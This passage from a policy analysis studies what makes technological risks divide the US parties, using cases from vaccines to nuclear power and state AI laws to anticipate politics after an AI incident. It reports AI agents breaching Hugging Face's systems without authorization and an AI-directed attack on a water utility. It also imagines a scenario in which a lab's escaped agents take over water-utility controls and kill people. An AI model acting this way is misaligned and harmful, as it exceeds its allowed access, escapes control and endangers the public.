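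The program affected almost no American company or household, and few voters had heard of it. That made it easier to pass than a law on frontier AI, which would affect some of the country's most valuable companies.

### Two vaccines against cancer

The law professor Dan Kahan thinks the way an issue enters politics can decide whether it divides people. His main evidence is a comparison of the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, of the liver and the cervix respectively. Federal health officials recommended that all children get the hepatitis B vaccine and, years later, that all girls aged 11 or 12 get the HPV vaccine. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little trouble, but of the dozens that considered requiring the HPV vaccine, almost all refused.

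*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) blames the political conflict over the HPV vaccine Gardasil on decisions by its maker, Merck. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls because only women faced a cancer risk serious enough to justify the hurry. News coverage then turned to whether the shot would encourage teenage girls to have sex. Merck also paid for a national campaign for state legislatures to require the vaccine, working through Women in Government, a group that many religious conservatives distrusted. In early 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas, a Republican who had received campaign money from Merck, ordered a school requirement. The legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

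Kahan and Landrum say that health boards, which are largely insulated from politics, normally decide which vaccines schools require. If the boards had made that decision for the HPV vaccine, parents would have heard about it from their pediatricians instead of from a political fight. Religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose the vaccine if legislatures did not mandate it. Merck had a reason to hurry its vaccine, Gardasil, because GlaxoSmithKline was preparing a rival. But regulators approved Gardasil for boys in 2009, so Merck could have avoided the problem of a girls-only vaccine by waiting three years.

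Two experiments support parts of this account. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) divided 1,538 American adults into three groups. One read no arguments about the vaccine, another read arguments for and against it from unnamed sources, and the third read the same arguments from fictional experts whose values participants could guess. Balanced arguments pushed people with opposing cultural values further apart. Kahan and Landrum explain that the disagreement grew when each expert took the side people with similar values would expect, and disappeared when people saw an expert who shared their values argue for the position they were inclined to reject.

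In the other experiment, 598 adults read an invented news brief about a proposed HPV vaccine requirement (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010, *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*). The two versions differed only in the headline and closing sentences, which described either agreement or conflict among politicians and doctors. Support for the requirement was 37.3% among people who read about agreement and 22.8% among those who read about conflict. Support for vaccines in general did not change.

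Gollust and colleagues had no group that read a neutral brief, so the 14-point difference could mean that conflict lowered support, that agreement raised it, or both. They also measured overall support, not the gap between the parties. News of conflict might make people in both parties more cautious without dividing them.

An issue can stay politicized after the original dispute has died down. Fowler and Gollust found that once the news had treated the HPV vaccine as a political fight, later stories kept doing so even as coverage declined, according to Wesleyan University's *Fowler on the Effects of Politicization of Vaccines in the Media*.

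### Problems with the comparison

State legislatures were more involved with the hepatitis B vaccine than Kahan and Landrum suggest. A North Dakota legislative committee held a hearing on a hepatitis B bill, and Ohio's legislature passed a school requirement in 1999, according to Newswise's *Doctors Call for Hepatitis B Vaccine Moratorium for Schoolchildren*.

The hepatitis B vaccine was also controversial. In February 1999 the conservative group Eagle Forum (1999) attacked compulsory shots as something to expect in Communist China. That July a group of physicians demanded a moratorium (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Doctors call for moratorium on hepatitis B vaccine*, 1999). But 41 states already required the vaccine by then, so the opposition came too late to stop those requirements, whereas opponents of the HPV vaccine organized before the first requirement took effect.

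Doctors had also used the hepatitis B vaccine for a decade or more before most states required it, while Michigan legislators proposed requiring Gardasil three months after its approval. Regulators approved the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981 and a genetically engineered one in 1986, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum say. A parent could reasonably have wanted a longer safety record for Gardasil. The Guttmacher Institute notes that critics of Merck's campaign included mainstream public health groups as well as abstinence advocates and vaccine skeptics.

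The hepatitis B vaccine had other advantages. In the 1980s and early 1990s, news reports often compared the disease to AIDS and described it as a danger to almost everyone. From 1993, a federal program paid to vaccinate uninsured children. Many state requirements covered babies and kindergartners, which raised fewer questions about sex than a shot for 11-year-old girls.

The HPV dispute was also more cultural than partisan. Perry, a Republican, ordered a vaccination requirement, and Bill Richardson, a Democrat, vetoed one in New Mexico. Kahan's account of how the route matters is plausible, but the two vaccines differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the route's effect.

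Partisan differences over the hepatitis B vaccine eventually emerged despite the quieter route. In a survey that ended on December 1, 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party, said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences*, 2025). Days later, a federal panel chosen by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that all newborns get the shot (KFF, *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 2025). In January 2026, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that the vaccine was safe (KFF, 2026).

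The gap therefore existed before the panel voted and was about the same size afterward. It may have opened during the pandemic or Kennedy's rise, but we can't date it without older polls. Behavior may be changing too. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that about a third of newborns did not get the vaccine at birth in the first half of 2026, although a judge had temporarily restored the old recommendation in March.

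### Genetically modified food

Democrats and Republicans have similar views on the safety of genetically modified food, though the public is more likely than scientists to doubt it. In surveys that Pew published in 2015, 88% of scientists and 37% of the public said such food was safe to eat. In 2016, about four in ten Democrats and about four in ten Republicans told Pew it was worse for people's health than other food.

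Kahan and colleagues had listed genetically modified food among America's "cultural issues", alongside abortion, but it did not divide the parties, so even experts on polarization can misjudge which risks will divide people. This was probably partly because neither party's leaders made it a campaign issue. It also has opponents on both sides, as some on the left distrust large seed companies and some on the right want food to be natural.

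Congress fought over labels for genetically modified food. Vermont passed a law requiring them in 2014, and food companies asked for a federal law to override it. In July 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a weaker national standard that let companies use a scannable code instead of words. The bill passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, with members of both parties on each side. Federal preemption can therefore cause a bitter fight without dividing Congress along party lines. Some Republicans have likewise opposed the AI industry's attempts at preemption because they want to protect state laws.

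### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Of the cases here, nuclear power most clearly shows the parties moving apart after a domestic accident. Both had supported it since the 1950s, though a protest movement was growing by the mid-1970s. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It released little radiation, but more than 100,000 people left the area.

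President Carter, a Democrat who had trained as a nuclear engineer in the Navy, visited the plant and appointed a commission to investigate. He did not turn against nuclear power, but many in his party did. In their 1980 platforms, Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while Republicans called for building more. Republican voters also became more supportive of nuclear power than Democratic voters. Besides the accident, the growing influence of environmentalists among Democrats and rising construction costs, which had already led utilities to cancel reactors, contributed to the change.

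The parties still differ on nuclear power, but they have cooperated on it. In a 2024 Pew survey, 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats favored building more nuclear plants. Support had risen by more than 10 points in both parties since 2020. In the summer of 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, directing regulators to make it easier to license new reactors. The Senate approved it 88 to 2.

Many Democrats had come to support reactors as a way to cut carbon emissions, while many Republicans supported them for domestic energy and competition with Russia and China. Parties can pass laws together for different reasons, even when they still see the danger differently. But this agreement took four decades to reach, and by then most voters were too young to have adult memories of the accident.

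### The Take It Down Act

Congress has passed some AI measures easily. The National AI Initiative Act, which mainly organized and funded research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The Take It Down Act of 2025 went further by regulating people and companies. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

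Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the Take It Down Act, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, co-led it. The House passed it 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Both votes against came from Republicans, and the Senate had passed it unanimously, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act," sending revenge porn bill*. Trump signed it in May (Ortutay, 2025, *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’*).

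The bill had several advantages over a law on frontier AI. Its supporters could point to real victims, including teenagers who campaigned for it (TIME, 2025). Nobody had to accept a forecast to believe the harm was real, and no politician wanted to defend the people causing it. Removing images costs a large platform little, and Meta supported the bill. The bill also didn't regulate the development of AI models, so it raised no fear of losing a race with China.

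K-12 Dive reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a missed opportunity to help victims. Free-speech advocates feared that people would use the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. But these objections were not specific to either party.

The bill was popular in 2024, but House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote. Deseret News' *Congress bans revenge porn* (2025) credits much of the change to the president, who pushed for the bill after Melania Trump took up the cause. The harm, the remedy and the industry were much the same in both years, so this is good evidence that leaders can decide whether a bipartisan bill advances. It is weaker evidence about voters, who had probably never disagreed about the issue.

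Cruz's record also shows how much the type of AI risk matters, because he wrote this law but was suspicious of the September warnings about frontier AI.

### Which explanation fits best?

The table gives rough judgments of five conditions that might keep the parties in agreement. "Industry consent" means the main companies affected accepted the remedy.

| Case | Cheap remedy | Industry consent | Ideological stakes | Public attention | Leaders agreed | Result |
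|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987–88 | Yes | Partial | Medium | High | Yes | Agreement |
| Year 2000 repairs | No | Yes | Low | High | Yes | Agreement, except on liability |
| Soviet weapons, 1991 | Yes | Hardly relevant | Medium | Low | Mostly | Agreement |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Medium | Low | Mostly | Little conflict |
| HPV vaccine, 2006–07 | Yes | Maker lobbied for it | High | High | No | Cultural conflict |
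| Modified food | Yes | Only to weak labels | Low | Medium | Took no clear sides | No party gap in health worries |
| Nuclear power after 1979 | No | No | Medium | High | No | A gap, then shared support |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Low | Medium | Yes | Agreement |

A cheap remedy helps the parties keep agreeing, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Year 2000 repairs were among the most expensive ever made to computers, while the disputed HPV vaccine cost about $360 per girl. Agreement doesn't require low attention either, since the ozone hole and the Year 2000 problem were both constantly in the news. The remedy also doesn't have to suit everyone's ideology. A conservative president signed the ozone treaty even though it was international regulation of private business.

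Industry consent seems to matter most when companies give something up. DuPont's reversal on CFCs was persuasive because the company had defended them for years. Merck's enthusiasm for a mandate had the opposite effect because the company would have profited from it. The AI laboratories resemble both companies, because strict rules would cost them money but might also keep out competitors. Unlike DuPont, they have no safer substitute to sell.

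Agreement among leaders fits every case of agreement in the table, but when the evidence is a nearly unanimous vote in Congress, this mostly restates the result. It would be more useful to know why the leaders agreed, which the other four conditions may partly explain.

Eight cases are too few to separate five causes that tend to occur together, and choosing only cases in which the parties kept agreeing makes the problem worse. Suppose 80 of 100 technological risks had cheap remedies and 20 had expensive ones, and the parties kept agreeing on 90% of each kind. The cost of the remedy would then make no difference to agreement. But 72 of the 90 risks on which the parties agreed would have had cheap remedies, and someone who studied only those 90 might conclude that cheap remedies explained the agreement.

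A fairer test would be to list risks before anyone knows whether they will divide the parties, score each one on these conditions, and then see which ones do. The list would have to include risks that never make the news, because the parties may usually agree when nobody has a reason to fight.

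## Which features of an AI incident and of the response change the odds of division

How politicians respond to an AI incident probably affects party division more than the incident itself does. The best evidence is on whether leaders of both parties describe the danger in similar terms, and there is some good evidence on the remedy they propose. Researchers know much less about the effects of the incident's features, such as who was harmed or how near the next election was.

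The table covers five features of the incident and four of the response. The ratings are judgments, and most are low because nearly all the evidence comes from other risks. Nobody seems to have varied any of these features in an experiment about an AI incident.

| Feature | Agreement is more likely if | Division is more likely if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | A foreign enemy did | The government did | Weak |
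| Clarity of the cause | Both sides accept one account | Officials dispute or withhold the facts | Weak |
| Who suffers | Voters of both parties | Mostly one party's voters | Weak |
| Visibility of the harm | Leaders already agree | Leaders already disagree | Moderate |
| Nearness of an election | It is far off | It is close | Very weak |
| Who speaks first | Leaders of both parties give the same warning | One party warns and the other dismisses it | Strong on agreement, weak on order |
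| Remedy | Neither party objects to it on principle | It offends one party's values | Moderate |
| Who pays | Companies that accept the cost | An industry with close ties to one party | Weak |
| Who investigates | Experts without a stake | Officials who may be at fault | Weak |

### Features of the incident

A foreign enemy should unite the parties, since conflicts abroad produced most of the large rallies on Gallup's list and neither party trusts China on AI. The 2026 war with Iran, however, produced no rally. If the government caused the damage, the president's supporters have a reason to defend the government and the opposition has a reason to attack it.

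A clear cause, like that of the breach, gives people less to argue about. However, British voters grew more divided over who was to blame for the financial crisis even as they came to agree that the economy was in trouble, so a clear cause may only shift the argument to who is responsible.

Harm to voters of both parties may not make an incident less divisive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the party gap in caution persisted after the disease had hit Republican counties hard.

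Job losses are the harm from AI that researchers have studied most. In November 2023, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from the technology. They asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and what it would do to wages, hiring, prices and the quality of products. A statistical method called latent class analysis then grouped people by their pattern of answers rather than by party or income. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four groups that emerged:

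- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. According to *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, these beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and politicians could easily exploit them. But Democrats usually favor heavy regulation and Republicans usually favor limiting immigration, so either party could compete for the substituters.

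The survey is weak evidence about an incident like the breach. It measured opinion once, when chatbots were still new to the public, and it concerned the economy rather than agents that escape control. It also can't show whether people's beliefs about jobs shape their politics or their politics shape those beliefs.

Later data suggest that politics does affect how people see the threat to jobs and wages. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their own career opportunities and wages. *The Politics of AI* found that Democrats also use AI more often, but education explains that difference. The perceived risk of losing jobs to AI was the only partisan difference that education and occupation did not explain.

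Visible harm makes people pay attention, and in Zaller's model attention strengthens whatever message leaders are sending. Satellite maps of the ozone hole appeared while a Republican president was supporting a treaty, whereas COVID-19 deaths appeared when the parties were already quarreling. The public may see only some of the harm. According to Liu, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the Senate hearing in September that companies may never report many of the incidents their agents cause.

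An election should make division more likely, because politicians have more to gain from a fight and voters have more reason to be suspicious of a warning. House Speaker Mike Johnson raised that suspicion about the September warnings. But an election can also push a party toward the popular position, and Republicans who disagreed with Trump about AI may have been thinking about the midterms. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have tested the effect.

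### Four partisan triggers in state legislatures

The most direct evidence on how AI laws become partisan comes from the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four "partisan triggers" that can lead legislators to divide by party over a new issue:

1. how people define the problem
2. which policy tools they propose
3. which groups take part in the debate
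4. which established area of policy the issue becomes part of

A survey emailed to all 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Legislators in both parties agreed that AI needed attention. Overall, 96% of respondents wanted careful management of it, and 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. They disagreed more about how to regulate it and about its use by the police and the military.

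| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% | 12 |
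| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so chance could move any of these gaps by up to 18 points in either direction. The gaps on weapons, policing and formal regulation are too large to explain easily by chance. The small gaps are poor evidence of agreement, because the survey could have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 points. Fewer than 2% of the legislators answered, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

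Jacobson and colleagues also studied four laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, reading the votes, testimony and debates.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on algorithms that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and opponents replied that this was speculation. The Republican sponsor then focused on secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed a requirement that developers show their tools to be free of bias and unanimously passed the remaining transparency rules.

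A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before AI reviewed their video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no penalties and a Republican spoke for it, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

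A 2021 Colorado law required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer or economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

In 2022, a year after passing its insurance law, Colorado stopped police and schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems while it wrote rules for them. This measure was stronger than the insurance law, but it won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of that law. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The state's association of police chiefs also encouraged a pause.

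The two Colorado laws differed in all four triggers, so the comparison can't show which trigger mattered. The insurance law regulated private businesses and focused on racial discrimination, while the facial recognition law restricted the government and raised several other concerns. Academics may have persuaded Republicans, or Republicans may have been more willing to restrict the state than an industry. The study also covered only laws that passed, so it leaves out any bill that failed because of party conflict.

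Agreement on mild rules may not last either. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans accept a notification rule because it implicitly approves the technology, while some Democrats accept it as a first step toward stricter rules. Laws that require AI laboratories to publish safety plans may also draw support for conflicting reasons, and proposals to require government approval of models would test whether they do.

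### Features of the response

The strongest evidence is that agreement among leaders matters, and it comes from COVID-19, climate change and experiments on party messages. It is less clear that leaders help by speaking first. Members of both parties introduced bills seven weeks before Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. The bills may have made it easier for Republicans to contradict him, but they did not stop him from saying it. Voters may also have been following him before the breach. In the Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

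Experiments on solution aversion suggest that disliking a proposed remedy can make people doubt the danger. The legislators' 29-point gap on formal regulation indicates that Republicans would find this remedy unwelcome. Retraining is much less divisive. In an experiment described by Northeastern University, 6,000 Americans and Canadians read about job losses from AI or from companies moving work abroad, then judged possible responses. Retraining was by far the most popular, with support in both parties. People can evidently agree on a remedy while disagreeing about how much harm AI will do, though retraining wouldn't help with rogue agents.

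Who pays may affect partisan division mainly through the industries each party listens to. Republican legislators ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. In Colorado, the insurers would have borne the cost, and Republicans opposed the bill. In Idaho, the new algorithms threatened companies that sell bail bonds, and their trade association helped write the rules that Republicans passed. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for damage by AI agents. Developers would then pay for the damage, but AI laboratories and their investors could lobby against the rule, as the insurers did in Colorado.

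A trusted investigator should make it harder for either party to dismiss the findings. In a 2025 Pew survey, only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Republicans, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. That gap probably depends on which party holds the White House, so one party's voters will usually doubt a purely federal investigation from the start. Academics might be more widely trusted, since legislators in both parties ranked them second on average among seven sources of advice on AI's ethical and social effects. A lawsuit could also put facts on the record without a vote in Congress, though litigation is slow. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California over the breach the day before the Senate hearing, and OpenAI called the suit meritless.

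One experiment could test all nine features at once. If each feature had two versions, there would be 512 (2⁹) possible news stories about the same accident, and each participant would read one at random. With 2,000 Democrats and 2,000 Republicans, the researchers could measure each feature's average effect on the party gap to within about 6 points. A news story can't reproduce months of political argument, so leaders' messages might have larger effects in real life.

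### Policy subsystems and quiet lawmaking

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish between two ways of making policy. Most of the time, the same small set of agencies, legislative committees, companies and experts, called a policy subsystem, handles a subject. They tend to describe it in technical terms, and policy changes in small steps that few outsiders notice. A disaster, a scandal or a campaign that presents the subject as a moral question can bring in presidents, party leaders and the public. Policy can then change suddenly, but it also becomes a partisan issue.

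Frontier AI doesn't yet have a settled policy subsystem, so advocates can try to attach it to an existing one that suits them, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, supporters of the facial recognition law combined policing with education, which made the bill look less like another fight over criminal justice. Supporters of a frontier AI law could present it as protection for power grids and water systems. A law about autonomous weapons would start with a much wider gap between the parties.

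The case for legislating quietly is that politicians have little to gain from a fight few voters are following. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) cited a pre-breach survey in which AI ranked 29th among voters' concerns. A Republican who voted for an AI safety rule then would have had little reason to fear a primary challenge over it. The 2019 Illinois bill left its House committee without debate, and the program to secure Soviet weapons passed although few voters had heard of it.

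A major AI bill is hard to pass quietly during a crisis. After the September warnings, no committee could have passed one unnoticed, and Trump would have attacked one he disliked. Narrow provisions are easier to pass quietly. Congress can still put a reporting requirement into the annual defense bill while the parties argue about something else, and it could draft the text before the next incident.

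The stronger objection is that quiet lawmaking leaves out the public. If voters aren't watching, those who can afford lobbyists have the most influence. Two of the three witnesses who registered support for the Illinois bill in a House committee represented the Chamber of Commerce, and Idaho's bail industry had a financial interest in the rules it helped write. Most Americans want independent safety standards for AI, but a private negotiation between senators and laboratories might not produce them. If the negotiation later became public, it would also seem to confirm the complaint that the laboratories want to write their own rules.

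Avoiding publicity therefore seems best suited to modest measures, such as incident reports and access for outside testers. A pause or an approval system would cost companies billions of dollars, and they would fight it in public even if its sponsors wanted to keep it quiet.

### The breach, the Minab strike and the Binance theft

Two other incidents in 2026 had some connection with AI. On February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. In late October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

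| | Hugging Face breach | Minab school strike | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it | OpenAI's agents | Probably the US military | North Korea, according to the FBI |
| Role of AI | Central | Disputed | Minor |
| Harm | Unauthorized access to a company's systems | More than 165 deaths, many of them children | $6.3 billion stolen |
| Time until the midterms | Over three months | Eight months | About a week |
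| Main investigators | OpenAI and a Senate subcommittee | The Pentagon | The FBI and Binance |
| Democratic reaction | Demands for safety reviews and new laws | Demands for the findings | A call for stricter oversight of cryptocurrency |
| Republican reaction | Divided between concern and dismissal | Trump doubted US responsibility, but some senators pressed the Pentagon | No comparable prominent statement |

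The Minab strike divided politicians over the facts, although early findings were fairly clear. The military's first internal investigation found that US forces were probably responsible, and people familiar with it blamed outdated intelligence. But Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the Pentagon's findings in July.

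But senators of both parties had already cooperated less publicly, even though the incident itself had drawn wide attention. They added a clause to the annual defense bill that would withhold most of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

The argument was mostly about civilian deaths and secrecy. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that officials also blamed over-reliance on AI, but Palantir, whose targeting system the military used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

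After the Binance theft, Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, called for stronger accountability in cryptocurrency (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack*, 2026). She also criticized federal deregulation and regulators' decisions to drop past cases, according to an AI-written report from Basis Desk (*Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3B Binance Hack*, 2026). Three days later, Scripps News reported that the FBI had accused North Korea of the theft (*FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). The hackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. Weeks and Kharif also treated the theft as a story about cryptocurrency (*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, 2026).

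Only the breach started a political argument about AI itself. Politicians fitted the other two incidents into existing disputes, about a war and about financial regulation. This is what the fourth trigger predicts, and it means an AI system could contribute to many deaths without changing the debate on AI safety.

The Binance theft is also mild evidence against two of the expectations in the first table. It happened about a week before an election but caused no prominent fight between the parties, and the administration's policies still drew criticism even though the culprit appeared to be foreign. But three incidents are too few to separate the effects of nine features, especially when all three happened under the same president.

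### One incident under two responses

Suppose that in spring 2027 an American laboratory's AI agents escape from a test and enter the control systems of water utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Two million people have no safe tap water for four days, and several die. Such an incident is at least conceivable. Liu reported that Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators in September about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the controls and tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed the defaults. Gaudette said many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

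In the first response, the laboratory publishes its records within two days. The president and the Democratic leaders of Congress appear together and call the accident a serious warning. They appoint a panel of engineers whom both parties accept. The first bill requires laboratories to secure their tests and report escapes, and makes the developer pay for the damage.

In the second response, the laboratory releases little information. Democratic leaders blame the president within hours and demand a national licensing agency. The president says that the failure was an ordinary equipment problem and that Democrats are using it to shut down American AI. Each party holds its own hearings, and water customers pay for the repairs through higher bills.

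The numbers below show the share of each party that considers escaped AI agents a serious danger. They are a judgment about what might follow, not a forecast.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Two months after the first response | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Two months after the second response | 85% | 48% | 37 |

Democrats end up more worried after the second response, but the average across two equally sized parties is lower, at about 67% compared with 73%. A bill would also be much less likely to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

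The direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. Most of the estimated difference comes from what the president and Democratic leaders say, because that feature has the best evidence. If the president dismissed the accident but everything else followed the first response, the gap might be around 25 points. If several Republican senators and Ohio's Republican politicians then contradicted him, it might be closer to 15.

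The first response may be hard to achieve, because a president who has called the danger a hoax would have to publicly change position, and Democrats would have to give up an attack that might win them votes. It could also produce a weaker law, because leaders who want to stay united may avoid any rule that would slow a laboratory down. A party angry enough to campaign on the accident might pass such a rule if it won the next election.

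## What has reduced party division on risks, and by how much

Most attempts to reduce party division over a risk have had small effects or none. Messages that change minds usually raise concern among Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, which leaves the gap as wide as before. A few approaches have narrowed the gap, mainly by changing who speaks for a policy or by getting people from both parties to discuss it for days.

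The table ranks the main approaches from best to weakest evidence. Almost all of the evidence is about COVID-19 and climate change.

| Approach | Raises concern or support in both parties? | Narrows the party gap? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and official guidance | Often, by a few points | Rarely | Strong |
| Friendly contact with the other side | No | Reduces dislike, but apparently not disagreement | Strong on dislike, fairly strong on issues |
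| Proposals from experts or both parties | Yes, compared with proposals from one party | Somewhat | Fairly strong |
| Endorsements by a party's own leaders | No, and they can put off the other party | Sometimes | Moderate, with conflicting results |
| Organized deliberation | Depends on the issue | Yes, among those who take part | Moderate |
| Advance warnings about politicization | They protect the effect of facts | Unknown | Moderate |
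| Advertising with trusted messengers | Probably | Hardly | Weak |
| Appeals to conservative values | Not reliably | In one early study, but replications mostly failed | Weak |

### Experts and bipartisan groups

Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of how a policy's proposer affects support for it, reported in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*. In August 2020 they showed 12,955 people in seven countries a plan for distancing and lockdowns. They randomly attributed it to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts such as the World Health Organization. People rated the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

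| Who proposed the plan | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politicians | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Conservative politicians | 0.66 | 0.93 | −0.27 |
| Experts or a coalition | about 1.13 | about 0.91 | about 0.22 |

The last row is an estimate from the overall averages. Liberals rated all the plans at 0.99 on average and the politicians' plans at about 0.86, so they must have rated the rest at about 1.13. The gap was clearly smaller than when liberals proposed the plan, but only slightly smaller than when conservatives did.

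People rated plans almost as highly when their side shared the credit in a coalition (0.93) as when the plans came from their side alone (1.00). Plans from the other side scored 0.66. The content of a plan mattered more than its source. A plan that put public health first scored 1.26, while one that put the economy first scored 0.49.

Party labels had a much larger effect when Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the same Americans about sharing vaccines with other countries, in the weeks around the 2020 election. Democrats rated a proposal from Joe Biden and other Democrats at 1.13 and one from Donald Trump and other Republicans at −0.15. Republicans rated their own party's proposal at 1.36 and the Democrats' at −0.05. Proposals from experts or a coalition averaged 0.96 across all respondents, about twice the average for proposals from one party.

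Experts can lose this advantage once politicians attack them. In October 2020, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, made people 5.5 points more likely to say they would take a COVID-19 vaccine, with no clear difference between the parties. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect had disappeared by April 2021, after Trump had begun criticizing Fauci harshly. The comparison is imperfect because the second survey covered only people who were still unvaccinated, who were presumably harder to persuade.

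### Endorsements from a party's own leaders

If party cues can make people doubt a danger, they might also make people take it seriously. Pink and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican leaders endorse the COVID-19 vaccine reported intentions to get it that were 5.7% higher than a control group's and 7.0% higher than those of Republicans who saw Democratic leaders endorse it. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

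*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result in a smaller experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump recommending the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer yes rather than no when asked about getting it.

Baxter-King and colleagues found less encouraging results. In their October 2020 survey of 14,946 Americans, telling people that Trump had endorsed a vaccine raised interest among strong Republicans but lowered it among Democrats, and average interest fell by 9 points. Among 7,249 unvaccinated people the next spring, endorsements by politicians and celebrities had no effect or a negative one. Biden's lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, with little difference between the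 parties. These results may differ from those of the other two studies because this one only named the endorser in a survey question, and a video of Trump recommending the vaccine may be more convincing.

These results also show that the gap between the parties can narrow without making anyone safer. If Democrats start out more supportive of a safety measure than Republicans, an endorsement that reduces Democratic support will narrow the gap.

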